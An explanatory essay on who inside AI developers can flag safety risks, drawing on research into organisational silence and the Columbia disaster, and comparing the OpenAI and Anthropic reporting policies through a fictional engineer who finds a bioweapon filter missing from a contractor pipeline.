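# Who Should Be Allowed to Flag Risk Inside an AI Developer

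## What does it mean to flag a risk, and who might be allowed to do it?

The people who build advanced AI models often see signs of danger before regulators, customers or journalists can. Flagging a risk means telling someone with the power to act that a system, practice or decision may be dangerous. AI developers, legislators and employees disagree about who inside a company should be able to do this, how they should do it, and what protection they should have afterwards.

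Suppose an engineer maintains storage systems at an AI developer. The company runs a safety filter, a smaller program that reads each exchange with its model and blocks those that would help somebody build a biological weapon. While investigating an unrelated bug, the engineer opens the logs for the data pipeline that outside contractors use to chat with the model and rate its answers, and she finds no trace of the filter. It may be off, perhaps because another team disabled it for a test, or it may be running and only its logging has failed. She can't tell which from the logs. The engineer is fictional, but Anthropic has disclosed a real failure of this kind, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

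### From noticing to deciding

Her warning involves four steps: noticing, reporting, assessing and deciding. Noticing a problem takes access and some idea of what is normal. She could open the logs, and she knew the filter should have left entries there. Reporting it takes a channel and some willingness to use it. She might write to her manager, fill in a form or post in a forum. Assessing the report takes expertise and time, because somebody has to establish whether the filter was off, for how long, what the contractors typed while it was off and how much harm could follow. Deciding what to do takes authority. An executive or a board might switch the filter back on, suspend the pipeline, inform a government, or judge the risk small and carry on.

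A rule about who may flag a risk governs only the reporting. It doesn't require anyone to look at the logs or give the engineer a vote on the pipeline. OpenAI (2026) states in its Raising Concerns Policy that when someone escalates a safety concern, the review aims to determine whether the right people are making the decision with sufficient information. The reviewers may well conclude that they are, in which case the warning can do nothing more and the pipeline stays as it was.

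Some of the worry about giving staff a voice concerns steps other than flagging. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives who fear that their companies will become unmanageable, or that staff will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Letting everybody make decisions probably would make a company unmanageable, but it is much less clear that letting everybody report risks would, although somebody has to read the reports.

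Reporting and assessing overlap, since the engineer has to do a little assessing before she says anything. If a rule required her to prove that the filter was off, she would need access to systems she has never touched, and she might well drop the matter. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, asks in the company survey behind its *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) whether a policy protects people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, without requiring certainty. OpenAI's own test for a safety concern is a reasonable belief that it needs further attention. Under a standard like that, she can report that the log is empty even if she does not know why.

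### Three arrangements, and where each assumes the knowledge is

A company-wide channel, such as a hotline, a form or a discussion forum, lets any employee raise a concern. Anthropic, for example, lists a general concern-sharing forum among its channels for staff. Such channels rest on the assumption that knowledge of danger is spread across the company and that nobody can predict who will hold the piece that matters. The storage engineer who found the gap has no safety duties. The European Commission's *Whistleblower (Directive 2019/1937)* makes a similar point about organisations in general, that people at work are often the first to know of a threat to the public. *AI Companies*, a campaign page by the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), applies this to AI, where models are opaque enough that many risks are visible only to people with internal access.

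A specialist panel is a small group whose members serve because of their expertise or position. They assess risks and then advise or decide what to do. This arrangement assumes that noticing something odd is easy, but that few people can tell whether it is dangerous. In its pure form, only the panel and the safety teams that work with it flag risks. The engineer mentions the empty log to her manager, and the panel hears about it only if someone thinks it is worth the panel's time.

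OpenAI has a panel, the Safety Advisory Group, but does not limit the raising of concerns to its members. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes passages of OpenAI's safety rules that let any employee raise concerns about violations of the rules or about how the company applies them. The passages also commit the company to documenting the panel's decisions and reasoning. A panel assesses concerns and sometimes makes decisions, whereas a channel only passes concerns on, so any comparison of the two is inexact.

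Anonymous forecasting means collecting employees' probabilities for defined events without showing who gave which number. For example, a company might ask its engineers how likely it is that, by the end of June, someone will discover a pipeline on which the safety filter has been off for more than a week. If the median answer is 2%, executives learn that their staff are not very worried, whereas a median of 30% shows that many people close to the systems expect trouble, but doesn't show where they expect it.

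Forecasting is based on the assumption that people hold knowledge in fragments too small for a report, or as doubts they would not sign their names to. It suits the engineer badly once she has seen the log, because a probability cannot convey the location and date she now has. It would have suited her better a month earlier, when she had only a feeling that the contractor pipeline had grown in a hurry and that nobody was responsible for it. Somebody also has to think of the question to forecast, which is difficult when nobody foresaw the danger.

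### The possible flaggers

Safety researchers built the filter and know best what it should catch, but they may never have a reason to open a storage log, while other engineers see the infrastructure. Non-technical staff know things that neither group does. For example, the person who manages the data-labelling vendor's contract may know how loosely the vendor vets its hires, which affects how serious a missing filter is. The contractors use the model all day and could be the first to find that it answers questions it should refuse. A former employee may remember that somebody switched the filter off for what was supposed to be a week and never switched it back on.

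Each additional group brings its own difficulties. A contractor works for another firm, may not know why the system was built the way it was, and may not have the account needed to open an internal form. A former employee's knowledge becomes outdated. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), broader coverage may make companies more accountable but costs more, because developers may need extra reporting channels and legal arrangements for contractors and third parties.

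Standards disagree about who should be covered. One of the broadest, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), asks a policy to cover at least current and former employees, contractors, shareholders, suppliers, job applicants and anyone who helps another person to report. The European Union's whistleblower law, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), covers information that people acquired through past or current work. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, is much more restrictive. It protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the summary in Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises that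 definition as narrow. In effect, SB 53 is a specialists-only rule that probably covers the researcher who built the filter but excludes the storage engineer.

These lists mostly concern protection from retaliation. Retaliation is harm done to an employee for raising a concern, and it ranges from being left out of meetings to being fired. Permission to use a channel is separate, because a company can invite everyone to raise concerns without protecting all of them from retaliation.

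### Broken rules, and dangers that no rule covers

Whether the engineer has found a violation depends on what the company has promised. Most of the relevant promises are in its safety framework, the published rules by which a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer oversees. The engineer has found a violation if the framework commits the company to running the filter on all traffic. If it covers only traffic from the public, nobody has broken a rule, but a contractor with bad intentions can still extract the same instructions from the model.

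The rules also change, so the same conduct could be a violation under one version and not under the next. Anthropic released its first RSP in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023) and had reached the eighth version by May 2026, when it revised the threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

The difference matters most to whoever has to assess the report. If a rule was broken, that person can check what the rule requires and whether the filter ran. If no rule covers the danger, they have to judge how likely harm is and which trade-offs are acceptable, and sensible colleagues can disagree about both. That may be why reporting systems have tended to start with rule-breaking. The European Union defines a report as the communication of "information on breaches", including reasonable suspicions of them. OpenAI's earlier policy (2024) described the AI safety matters that staff might raise as violations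 of law, regulation or company policy, and sent concerns about launches or strategy to the teams in charge of them.

OpenAI's 2026 policy adds a separate category, "AI Safety Concerns", for any good-faith concern that its technology could pose a risk of harm. This category overlaps somewhat with misconduct. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, among the safety concerns. The engineer's report would be about misconduct if someone had disabled her filter knowing that this breached a policy, but it would more likely count as a safety concern if they had disabled it by accident.

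California has widened its law in a similar way. The Institute for Law & AI (2025) noted in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that the state already protected employees who report violations of law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) adds protection for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one where the model helps with a biological weapon. The engineer, who has only an empty log, would need reasonable cause to believe in a danger of that size to be protected under this provision.

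The same statute links the two categories by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a breach of the framework can also be a breach of the law. Anthropic keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet this requirement and describes the RSP as voluntary. A breach of the RSP alone would break a company promise but not necessarily any statute.

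### Who learns her name, and who hears the warning

With a confidential report, somebody knows who made it and promises not to tell, while a system for anonymous reports prevents anyone from finding out. OpenAI's policy provides for both. The company shares the names in a report only with people who need to know them, and it also runs an Integrity Line that accepts anonymous reports. It says it cannot access the data that would identify an anonymous reporter, though staff can still send that person questions through the line. The current and former employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter asked for a *verifiably* anonymous process, so that nobody would have to take such assurances on trust.

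The content of a report can reveal who wrote it, and no software can prevent that. If only three people can open those logs, a detailed account of them narrows the author to those three. A probability alone reveals much less, which is part of the appeal of forecasting, although in a small group even an unusual estimate may be easy to trace.

Internal reporting stays within the organisation, as in all three arrangements, while external reporting goes to an outside authority. Telling a regulator is also flagging, because a regulator has the power to act. Telling a newspaper is closer to asking other people to put pressure on those who have that power. OpenAI lets its staff go to the authorities without informing the company first. In announcing this policy, however, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements still forbid except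 in legally protected disclosures.

An outside evaluator falls somewhere between the two. It is an independent organisation given access to a developer's models or records to assess risk. For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic gave METR non-public material so that it could check the company's argument. METR assesses the risk, and Anthropic makes the decision. Evaluators may sometimes flag risks as well. AIWI reads Anthropic's policy on reporting RSP violations as apparently open to research partners and evaluation organisations.

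### False alarms, missed warnings and capture

If the filter was running all along and only the logging had failed, the engineer's report is a false alarm, a flag raised where there is no serious danger. If she is right but says nothing, or tells a manager who forgets, the result is a missed warning, which means someone saw a serious danger but word of it never reached anyone able to act. Failing to notice a danger at all is a separate problem that a reporting rule could not have directly fixed.

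The people affected by a false alarm notice it at once, because it takes up an afternoon or perhaps delays a launch, but a missed warning may have no consequences for years, and if no harm ever comes of it, nobody counts it. A company that judges by its own experience is therefore likely to think it has plenty of false alarms and hardly any missed warnings, whatever the true numbers are.

Opening a channel to more people is likely to catch more dangers and bring in more false alarms, but the false alarms can also cause missed warnings. If two hundred weak reports arrive in a month and one person reads them, the engineer's report may sit unread. Better assessors could reduce both false alarms and missed warnings.

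Forecasts have to be judged as a group, by whether the events that staff put at 30% happen about three times in ten. If staff put a failure at 30% and it does not happen, that is not a false alarm, since about seven in ten such failures would be expected not to happen.

The discussion so far assumes honest mistakes, but a channel can also be captured, meaning that it serves the interests of managers, shareholders or a faction instead of reporting risk. A manager whose launch depends on the contractors' ratings can file the engineer's report under known issues. Panel members who own company shares may keep concluding, without conscious dishonesty, that the evidence doesn't quite justify a delay. Employees who oppose a model's release could also capture the channel by filling it with poorly supported reports or agreeing among themselves to enter high numbers in a forecast. Errors caused by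 capture lean in one direction, which might help distinguish them from ordinary errors, but this is hard to do with only a handful of cases a year.

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) points out that senior managers know far more than the board of directors about what happens in the company. A reporting channel that ends with those managers may therefore fail when they are the problem. The paper proposes an internal audit team that can take a whistleblower's case to the board and advise the whistleblower on self-protection. The engineer's report could then reach the board even if a manager wanted to suppress it. The auditors would still be employees of the company, though, with some of the same reasons to keep quiet.

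## Why do employees who see a danger often say nothing?

Many employees besides auditors have reasons to keep quiet. In *Organizational silence* (2000), the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken gave that name to employees' shared habit of withholding concerns because speaking up seems dangerous or useless. They wanted to explain why almost everyone in some workplaces stays silent, rather than why one timid person does.

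### How a workplace learns to keep quiet

Morrison and Milliken's explanation starts with managers' dislike of bad news. Most people find criticism threatening, and managers may feel a particular need to avoid looking incompetent. *Sounds of Silence*, a shorter account of the theory by the same authors, adds that people see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and more threatening to their power than criticism from bosses. Many managers also hold beliefs they rarely state. They may assume that employees are out for themselves, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy company.

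Managers who believe these things have little reason to ask staff what they think. They keep decisions at the top, run few surveys and give staff few ways to pass information upward. If someone objects to a planned change, these managers assume the person feels threatened by it. When they do want feedback, they tend to ask people who already agree with them.

Employees work out together whether speaking up is safe or useful. Suppose a colleague criticises a plan in a meeting and fails to get an expected promotion a month later. Nobody knows whether the two events are connected, but the story spreads, and soon people believe that the company punishes critics. If managers ignore a few suggestions, staff may conclude that managers ignore all of them. These conclusions can keep people quiet even when they are exaggerated or wrong. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026,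 their colleagues could conclude that the company punishes people for speaking out, even if, as the company says, the dismissals had nothing to do with that.

The process is also hard for managers to see. They may take silence for consent, and staff who feel shut out may become less committed, which confirms the managers' low opinion of them. Morrison and Milliken expect the problem to be worse in companies with many layers of hierarchy and a long-serving top team. They also expect shared beliefs about speaking up to form more readily among people who are similar and depend on each other's work, which probably describes many AI research teams.

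The 2000 paper proposed a theory but did not test it. The results of a later survey, *Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence*, fit the theory fairly well. In the survey, supervisors' attitudes, top managers' attitudes and opportunities to communicate predicted how silent employees were.

### What employees held back

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 volunteers with full-time jobs from four part-time MBA classes, for 25 to 45 minutes each. The volunteers worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. The researchers asked them whether they had ever felt unable to raise a concern with someone above them, what the concern was, and what they thought would have happened if they had raised it. The researchers then sorted the answers into categories.

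Thirty-four of the 40 employees (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they considered important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. The subject they most often felt unable to raise was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). One man at a non-profit said he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about flaws in the research process. A fifth of the employees mentioned ethical or fairness issues.

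When asked why they stayed silent, 30% of respondents said they feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, and 25% thought speaking up would make no difference. Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion, was less common at 22.5%, and 20% did not want to hurt or embarrass somebody else. People could give several reasons, and many also cited their inexperience or low rank.

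With 40 interviewees, 30% is twelve people and 22.5% is nine, so the order of the reasons could easily change in another sample. The interviewees were also fairly young, and were remembering events that might have looked different at the time. Many of the concerns were about pay or careers, so the 85% is a poor guide to how many safety warnings go unspoken. The more useful finding is that the feared consequences were ordinary. Milliken and colleagues argue that people need the goodwill of others to do their jobs, and that a reputation for complaining can deprive them of information, cooperation and eventually good results. A company could ban all formal punishment without preventing these losses.

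Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Allowing more people to flag risks may therefore not produce more flags. Ten people who have all noticed a problem may be no more likely to report it than one, if they have all learned to be wary of reporting.

### Rules that nobody states

Some employees keep quiet even when their managers are approachable. In *Implicit Voice Theories*, James Detert and Amy Edmondson (2011) looked for an explanation in beliefs that people take for granted about when it is risky or improper to speak. They began with interviews at a large corporation. In HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*, Edmondson says they conducted more than 230, at all levels of a multinational high-tech company. They then used a survey to test whether the beliefs existed elsewhere, and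 in two further studies developed questionnaires to measure five of them. The answers helped predict silence even after the researchers had accounted for other known causes.

Put as rules, the five beliefs are roughly these:

- Criticising a process will offend whoever created it or runs it.
- You need solid data or a solution before you speak.
- You should not raise problems in front of your boss's boss.
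- You should tell your boss in private before saying anything in public.
- Pointing out problems will harm your career.

The storage engineer with the empty log has no solid data and no solution. If her manager set up the contractor pipeline, a report about it may feel like an accusation. Even if company policy requires only a reasonable belief, she may have learned long before she joined not to raise a problem without data or a solution.

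Employees who follow such rules don't always feel afraid. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that speaking can seem risky because it seems "wrong or out of place". Asking employees in a survey only whether they are afraid to raise concerns could therefore miss some of those who stay silent. Detert and Edmondson also found that people withheld suggestions for improvement, which one would expect managers to welcome.

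Highly educated, well-paid engineers may be no more likely to speak up than other employees. Detert, Burris and Harrison found that silence did not differ by education, income or gender among 439 full-time employees, according to a summary in *Debunking Four Myths about Employee Silence*. Feeling powerless may matter more. Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that it played a key role in silence across a laboratory experiment and two surveys, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*.

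### Why the better hospital units reported more mistakes

Edmondson came to the subject through a surprising result in a 1990s study of medication errors. She had expected well-led hospital units to make fewer errors, but the study detected more in units where staff rated the nurse manager's coaching more highly. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises the resulting 1996 paper. Over six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. A separate survey asked staff about their managers and colleagues. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days, and their correlation with coaching ratings was 0.74 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

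Edmondson thought staff under better managers were probably more willing to reveal mistakes, rather than more likely to make them. To check, another researcher, who had not seen the error rates or the survey, observed each unit and ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes. His ranking largely matched the error rates, though one unit was clearly out of place. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that one nurse in a punitive unit described being made to feel like a badly behaved two-year-old. Nurses in open units trusted colleagues not to make them feel worse about an error.

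How the errors came to light also supports her reading. The correlation with good coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because somebody volunteered them. It was 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with eight units. The sample is very small, however, and Edmondson acknowledged that she could not separate the errors people made from the errors anyone detected.

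She later called the difference between such units psychological safety, a climate in which people feel able to ask questions, admit mistakes and raise concerns without humiliation or punishment. It varied between units of the same hospital, so a company with one reporting channel may have dozens of local climates that determine who uses it. Detert and Treviño interviewed 89 people at a high-tech multinational for *Speaking up to higher-ups* (2010) and concluded that leaders at several levels, from immediate to senior managers, affected whether employees thought they could speak up.

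The hospital result is a problem for anyone who measures safety by counting reports. The number of reports is the number of problems multiplied by the share that people report. A team that reports 80% of its 10 problems files eight reports, while a team that reports 20% of its 20 problems files four and looks twice as safe despite having twice as many problems. An AI developer that receives three safety concerns in a year may be running its systems well, or its staff may have given up on reporting. To tell which, it needs a count of problems that doesn't depend on staff reporting them, like the one the chart reviews provided in the hospitals. It could check a random sample of pipelines for missing filters, then find out how many of those gaps staff had already reported.

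A high number of reports doesn't prove that a workplace is open. *Psychological safety and patient safety*, a 2025 review by Montgomery and colleagues, cites a radiation oncology study in which professional groups that felt less safe used the incident-reporting system more than physicians did. Perhaps people use a form when they don't feel safe telling a colleague. If so, a company-wide channel may be most valuable to the people who are least comfortable in meetings, and a rise in reports could mean that employees have become less comfortable raising concerns in conversation. The review also notes evidence that very high psychological safety can harm performance on routine tasks.

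Edmondson also describes research by Enno Siemsen and colleagues in several American manufacturing and service companies, which found that psychological safety helped people speak up when they lacked confidence in what they knew. At an AI developer, it would probably help most in such cases, because an early sign of danger may be only an odd log.

### How a concern weakened on its way up: Columbia

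Even employees who speak up can fail to get a warning through. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Debris Assessment Team, a group of NASA and contractor engineers, had to judge the damage. The launch film did not show enough, so they wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military might have been able to take. That August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that there had been three separate requests for images.

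Rodney Rocha, who co-led the team, sent his request for images through his engineering department instead of through the managers running the flight. Those managers took the request as something engineers would like to have rather than something the mission needed. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images, found none, and stopped the effort to get them.

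The engineers needed the images to show that the damage was probably serious, but they had to show this first to justify the images. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and close to irresponsible and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it to the managers. He later told ABC News that he was too low in the organisation to challenge Ham. Members of the team told the board that they had expected ridicule from peers and managers if they pressed the point.

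On 24 January the engineers presented their analysis to a manager, who summarised it for Ham's meeting. They had found no threat to the flight, but their analysis had large uncertainties, which the summary conveyed less clearly than the conclusion. Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The board judged that a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

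Hindsight makes the managers look more careless than they may have felt. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and investigators do not examine the worries that came to nothing. But the engineers involved were specialists whom NASA had asked to assess this very danger, which counts against the idea that silence mainly affects junior staff outside their field. An anonymous hotline might have carried Rocha's email, but it could not have supplied the formal requirement that Ham was looking for. A rule that managers must answer such a request in writing, and that the requesters can appeal, might have helped more.

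### Fear and futility

Employees who fear ridicule expect speaking up to harm them, while those who sense that managers have already decided expect it to change nothing. Citing earlier studies and reviews, Knoll, Neves and colleagues write in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* that vulnerability and futility are the most important reasons why employees withhold their views.

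Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to an expected-utility calculation, in which a person weighs outcomes by how likely they are. In a simple version, an employee speaks if *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that speaking leads to a fix, *B* is how much she values the fix, and *C* is how much she expects to lose by speaking. Suppose the engineer values a working filter at 100 and expects to lose 10. If she thinks speaking has a 5% chance of leading to a fix, the expected benefit is 5 and she stays silent. She would speak if an anonymous channel cut her expected loss to 2. If she thinks the chance is only 1%, the expected benefit is 1, and she stays silent even if the channel is perfectly anonymous.

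The calculation simplifies real decisions, and Milliken and colleagues point out that frightened people more easily remember things that confirm their fear, so they may overestimate the danger. But it still shows why anonymity helps only with fear. Anonymity may lower *p*, since an anonymous report can be harder to follow up and easier to dismiss. It also doesn't help someone who keeps quiet to protect a colleague, because the colleague will still be in the report. Anonymous forecasts have the same limit, since employees who expect executives to ignore the median have little reason to think hard about their estimates.

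Knoll and colleagues measured resigned silence and fearful silence separately among 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations. Teams that rated their manager as more open reported less silence of both kinds, with a stronger correlation for resigned silence (−0.78) than for fearful silence (−0.53). Organisations whose staff believed more strongly in the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson identified had more silence of both kinds, but this link was stronger for fearful silence (0.68) than for resigned silence (0.50).

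This suggests that a manager who listens does most to reduce silence among people who have given up, while silence from fear depends more on beliefs that one good manager may not change. The survey cannot confirm this, because it did not follow people over time, and employees who have given up may also rate their managers more harshly. Teams high in one kind of silence were usually high in the other.

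Employees who expect nothing to come of speaking up are sometimes right. *Speaking Up and Taking Action*, a 2024 paper on healthcare, notes that managers and senior leaders reject many of the good ideas that staff raise. The remedy is for someone with authority to read reports, act on the sound ones and tell people what happened. Morrison and Milliken recommend both anonymous channels and rewards for employees who bring sensitive information, but a company cannot easily reward someone who reports anonymously.

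### What AI employees think of their channels

There is much less evidence about AI developers than about hospitals. The best available evidence comes from AIWI, a whistleblower nonprofit that interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies and ran an anonymous survey. It reports that a large share of these insiders did not know about or did not understand their companies' internal whistleblowing systems. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap that could make their working lives harder.

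One respondent did not know the procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which is close to what the MBA students feared. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if an employee took training on the whistleblowing process. Where that is true, an employee cannot find out how to report without drawing attention to herself.

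AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or surveyed, how it found them or how the answers differed by company, so its "large share" cannot be converted into a percentage. People who distrust their employer may also be more willing to talk to an organisation that supports whistleblowers. AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their policies, and employees' ignorance of those policies helps its case. However, in its launch post, *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI acknowledges that conversations with insiders left it with an "okay" impression of at least one company's system. The findings date from 2025, before OpenAI's current policy, and some of the people AIWI spoke to might answer differently now.

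AI companies could settle much of this themselves. AIWI asks them to publish anonymous survey results on whether staff know, understand and trust the reporting channels, along with figures on how satisfied employees who reported concerns were and how many later left. When AIWI launched the campaign, none of the major developers published such figures. A useful survey would ask separately whether employees expect harm from reporting and whether they expect a response, because a more anonymous form would be wasted effort if the main problem is that they expect no response.

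## What do AI companies' own policies let staff report, and to whom?

An employee who doubts that anyone will respond to a report can check what the company has promised in writing, but outsiders can do so only if the company has published the promise. Of the nine developers graded in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a dedicated policy on raising AI safety concerns, and Anthropic's covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The others rely on general codes of conduct, describe their policies in survey answers, or publish nothing.

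Two cases help compare these policies. In the first, the storage engineer's company has promised in its safety framework to run its bioweapon filter on all traffic, and she finds that the contractor pipeline has been running without it. In the second, the company plans to let its newest model run research experiments for weeks with almost no human supervision. The plan breaks no law, the framework permits it and the right executives have approved it, but a researcher on the project thinks it could end in catastrophe. Unlike the engineer, the researcher has no broken promise to report and can only argue that the decision is wrong.

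### OpenAI: two tracks with different promises

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer version on 12 January 2026. The current version applies to employees, interns, agents and anyone else who provides services to the company. Former employees aren't on that list, but an appendix adds them, along with job applicants and shareholders, where European law requires it. OpenAI asks outside workers to tell their own employer first if their concern is about misconduct, doesn't involve OpenAI's own employees and isn't an emergency. A contractor employed by a data-labelling vendor who saw a colleague trying to get weapons instructions out of the model might therefore have to tell the vendor first.

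OpenAI handles a concern differently depending on whether it treats it as misconduct or as an AI safety concern. Staff can report misconduct to a manager, HR, the legal team, the compliance team or security investigators, or through the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that OpenAI opened in April 2024. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and, if the allegation is credible, gives the case to investigators, who gather documents and interview the people involved. The investigators may drop a report that is too vague, and they decide the outcome with "the appropriate manager". Unless there are extenuating circumstances, the person who made the report gets an update within 30 days, and later hears as much about the outcome as privacy and the law allow. If the allegations are serious, the company may also notify the Audit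 Committee of its board.

The track for AI safety concerns is looser. OpenAI would like staff to discuss these concerns during ordinary research and launch work, because judging them takes a lot of context. If that doesn't work, or they are uncomfortable trying it, they can go to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which the same team manages. The team consults experts on the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the concern, or pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. The company sets no deadline and promises only to tell the reporter when the review is over, though California's SB 53 requires monthly updates for some staff who report anonymously.

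The engineer's report could end up on either track, since a breach of OpenAI's AI policies counts as misconduct only if it was intentional. So whether she gets an investigation and an update within 30 days may depend on somebody's intent when the filter went off, which is hard to know without an investigation. OpenAI invites staff to report even when they aren't sure that something is misconduct, but the compliance team still has to decide which track applies, and the policy gives no rule for doubtful cases. A sensible rule would be to treat any apparent breach of the safety framework as possible misconduct until someone has established the facts.

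The researcher is better off than under the 2024 version, because his objection now easily counts as an AI safety concern. OpenAI's examples of such concerns include emerging risks from new capabilities and insufficient mitigations. He can raise the objection anonymously, and it may reach a committee of the board.

The reviewers only check who is deciding and on what information. If the executives have already read the researcher's argument and rejected it, the compliance team can close the matter without judging who is right. OpenAI warns staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong", and the policy contains no right of appeal. This is defensible, because a company could hardly reopen a launch decision every time an employee objected. The researcher's best chance is therefore to find a fact the executives lacked, such as a test result that never reached them, because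 a better argument from facts they already had may not change the outcome.

OpenAI seems to have dropped one protection for anonymous reporters. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report through the Integrity Line. The main text of the 2026 version has no such ban, though OpenAI still promises to respect requests for anonymity. A report's details can reveal who wrote it even if the software keeps the name hidden, and the old rule at least prohibited managers from asking around to identify the reporter.

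### Anthropic: more recipients for one kind of report

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to giving staff a way to anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer of possible noncompliance. The company published the detailed rules in December 2025. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and the reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was Jared Kaplan at the time. Reports about the officer's own behaviour went to Anthropic's president.

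This arrangement was awkward because the officer's duties include approving decisions to develop and deploy models. An employee who believed that Anthropic had released a model in breach of the RSP would often have been complaining to someone who had approved the release. Complaints about the officer went to the president, which helped a little, but the president is also a company executive.

Anthropic rewrote the rules for internal use in February 2026 and published them on 24 March. The new version adds reporting channels and, according to Anthropic, lets employees inquire informally about possible violations. That could matter a good deal to the engineer, who has no solid data, because she could ask whether the RSP requires a filter on contractor traffic without accusing anyone of switching it off.

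Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, contains the company's main promises about who receives a report. Staff can report anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among recipients including the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. When a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report is substantiated, and document both the report and the findings. The changelog lists no change to this clause since the February rewrite.

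The board also gets quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, whether or not investigators substantiated them. It hears promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk, and Anthropic may announce such a report publicly. The updates on unsubstantiated reports are more unusual. Executives who dismiss a report can't keep the directors from learning that someone made it, although a director who reads one line about it may not learn much. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff below the board decide case by case whether the directors hear about a concern.

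The clause guarantees that a report will reach a board member only if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. It does not guarantee the same for reports about the chief executive officer (CEO), who shares the final decision on risk assessments with that officer. The clause also sets no deadline for responding to the reporter. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic zero out of ten both for acknowledging reports within a week and for giving feedback within three months. If employees often stay quiet because they expect no response, the lack of a deadline is a serious gap that would take little effort to fix.

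Anthropic also tells reporters to leave protected technical details out of their reports. The engineer can report a missing filter without explaining how the filter works. But someone whose evidence is a detail of how Anthropic trains a model may have to make a vague report and hope that an investigator asks for the rest.

### When is something a breach of the RSP?

Anthropic's published reporting route covers only noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The company told the Future of Life Institute that it also has an internal policy that broadly covers potential violations of law, company policies and company standards. It has not published that policy, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

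The RSP includes a plan to maintain filters against chemical and biological weapons, which supports the engineer's case, but much depends on how firmly Anthropic has committed itself. The company publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and describe its safeguards. Under the RSP, it must keep its practices in line with those descriptions *or* track and report noteworthy deviations. A lapse in filtering might therefore comply with that clause if Anthropic recorded it and disclosed it later. The engineer's report would still be useful, because the company can't record a lapse it doesn't know about, but the person who assessed her report might have to conclude that nobody had broken the policy.

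Version 3.0 of the RSP made this problem worse. It introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". The company also turned some of its earlier promises about acceptable levels of risk into recommendations for the whole industry, which it has not committed to following alone. There are arguments for both changes, but fewer firm promises leave staff with fewer breaches to report, even if the risks stay the same.

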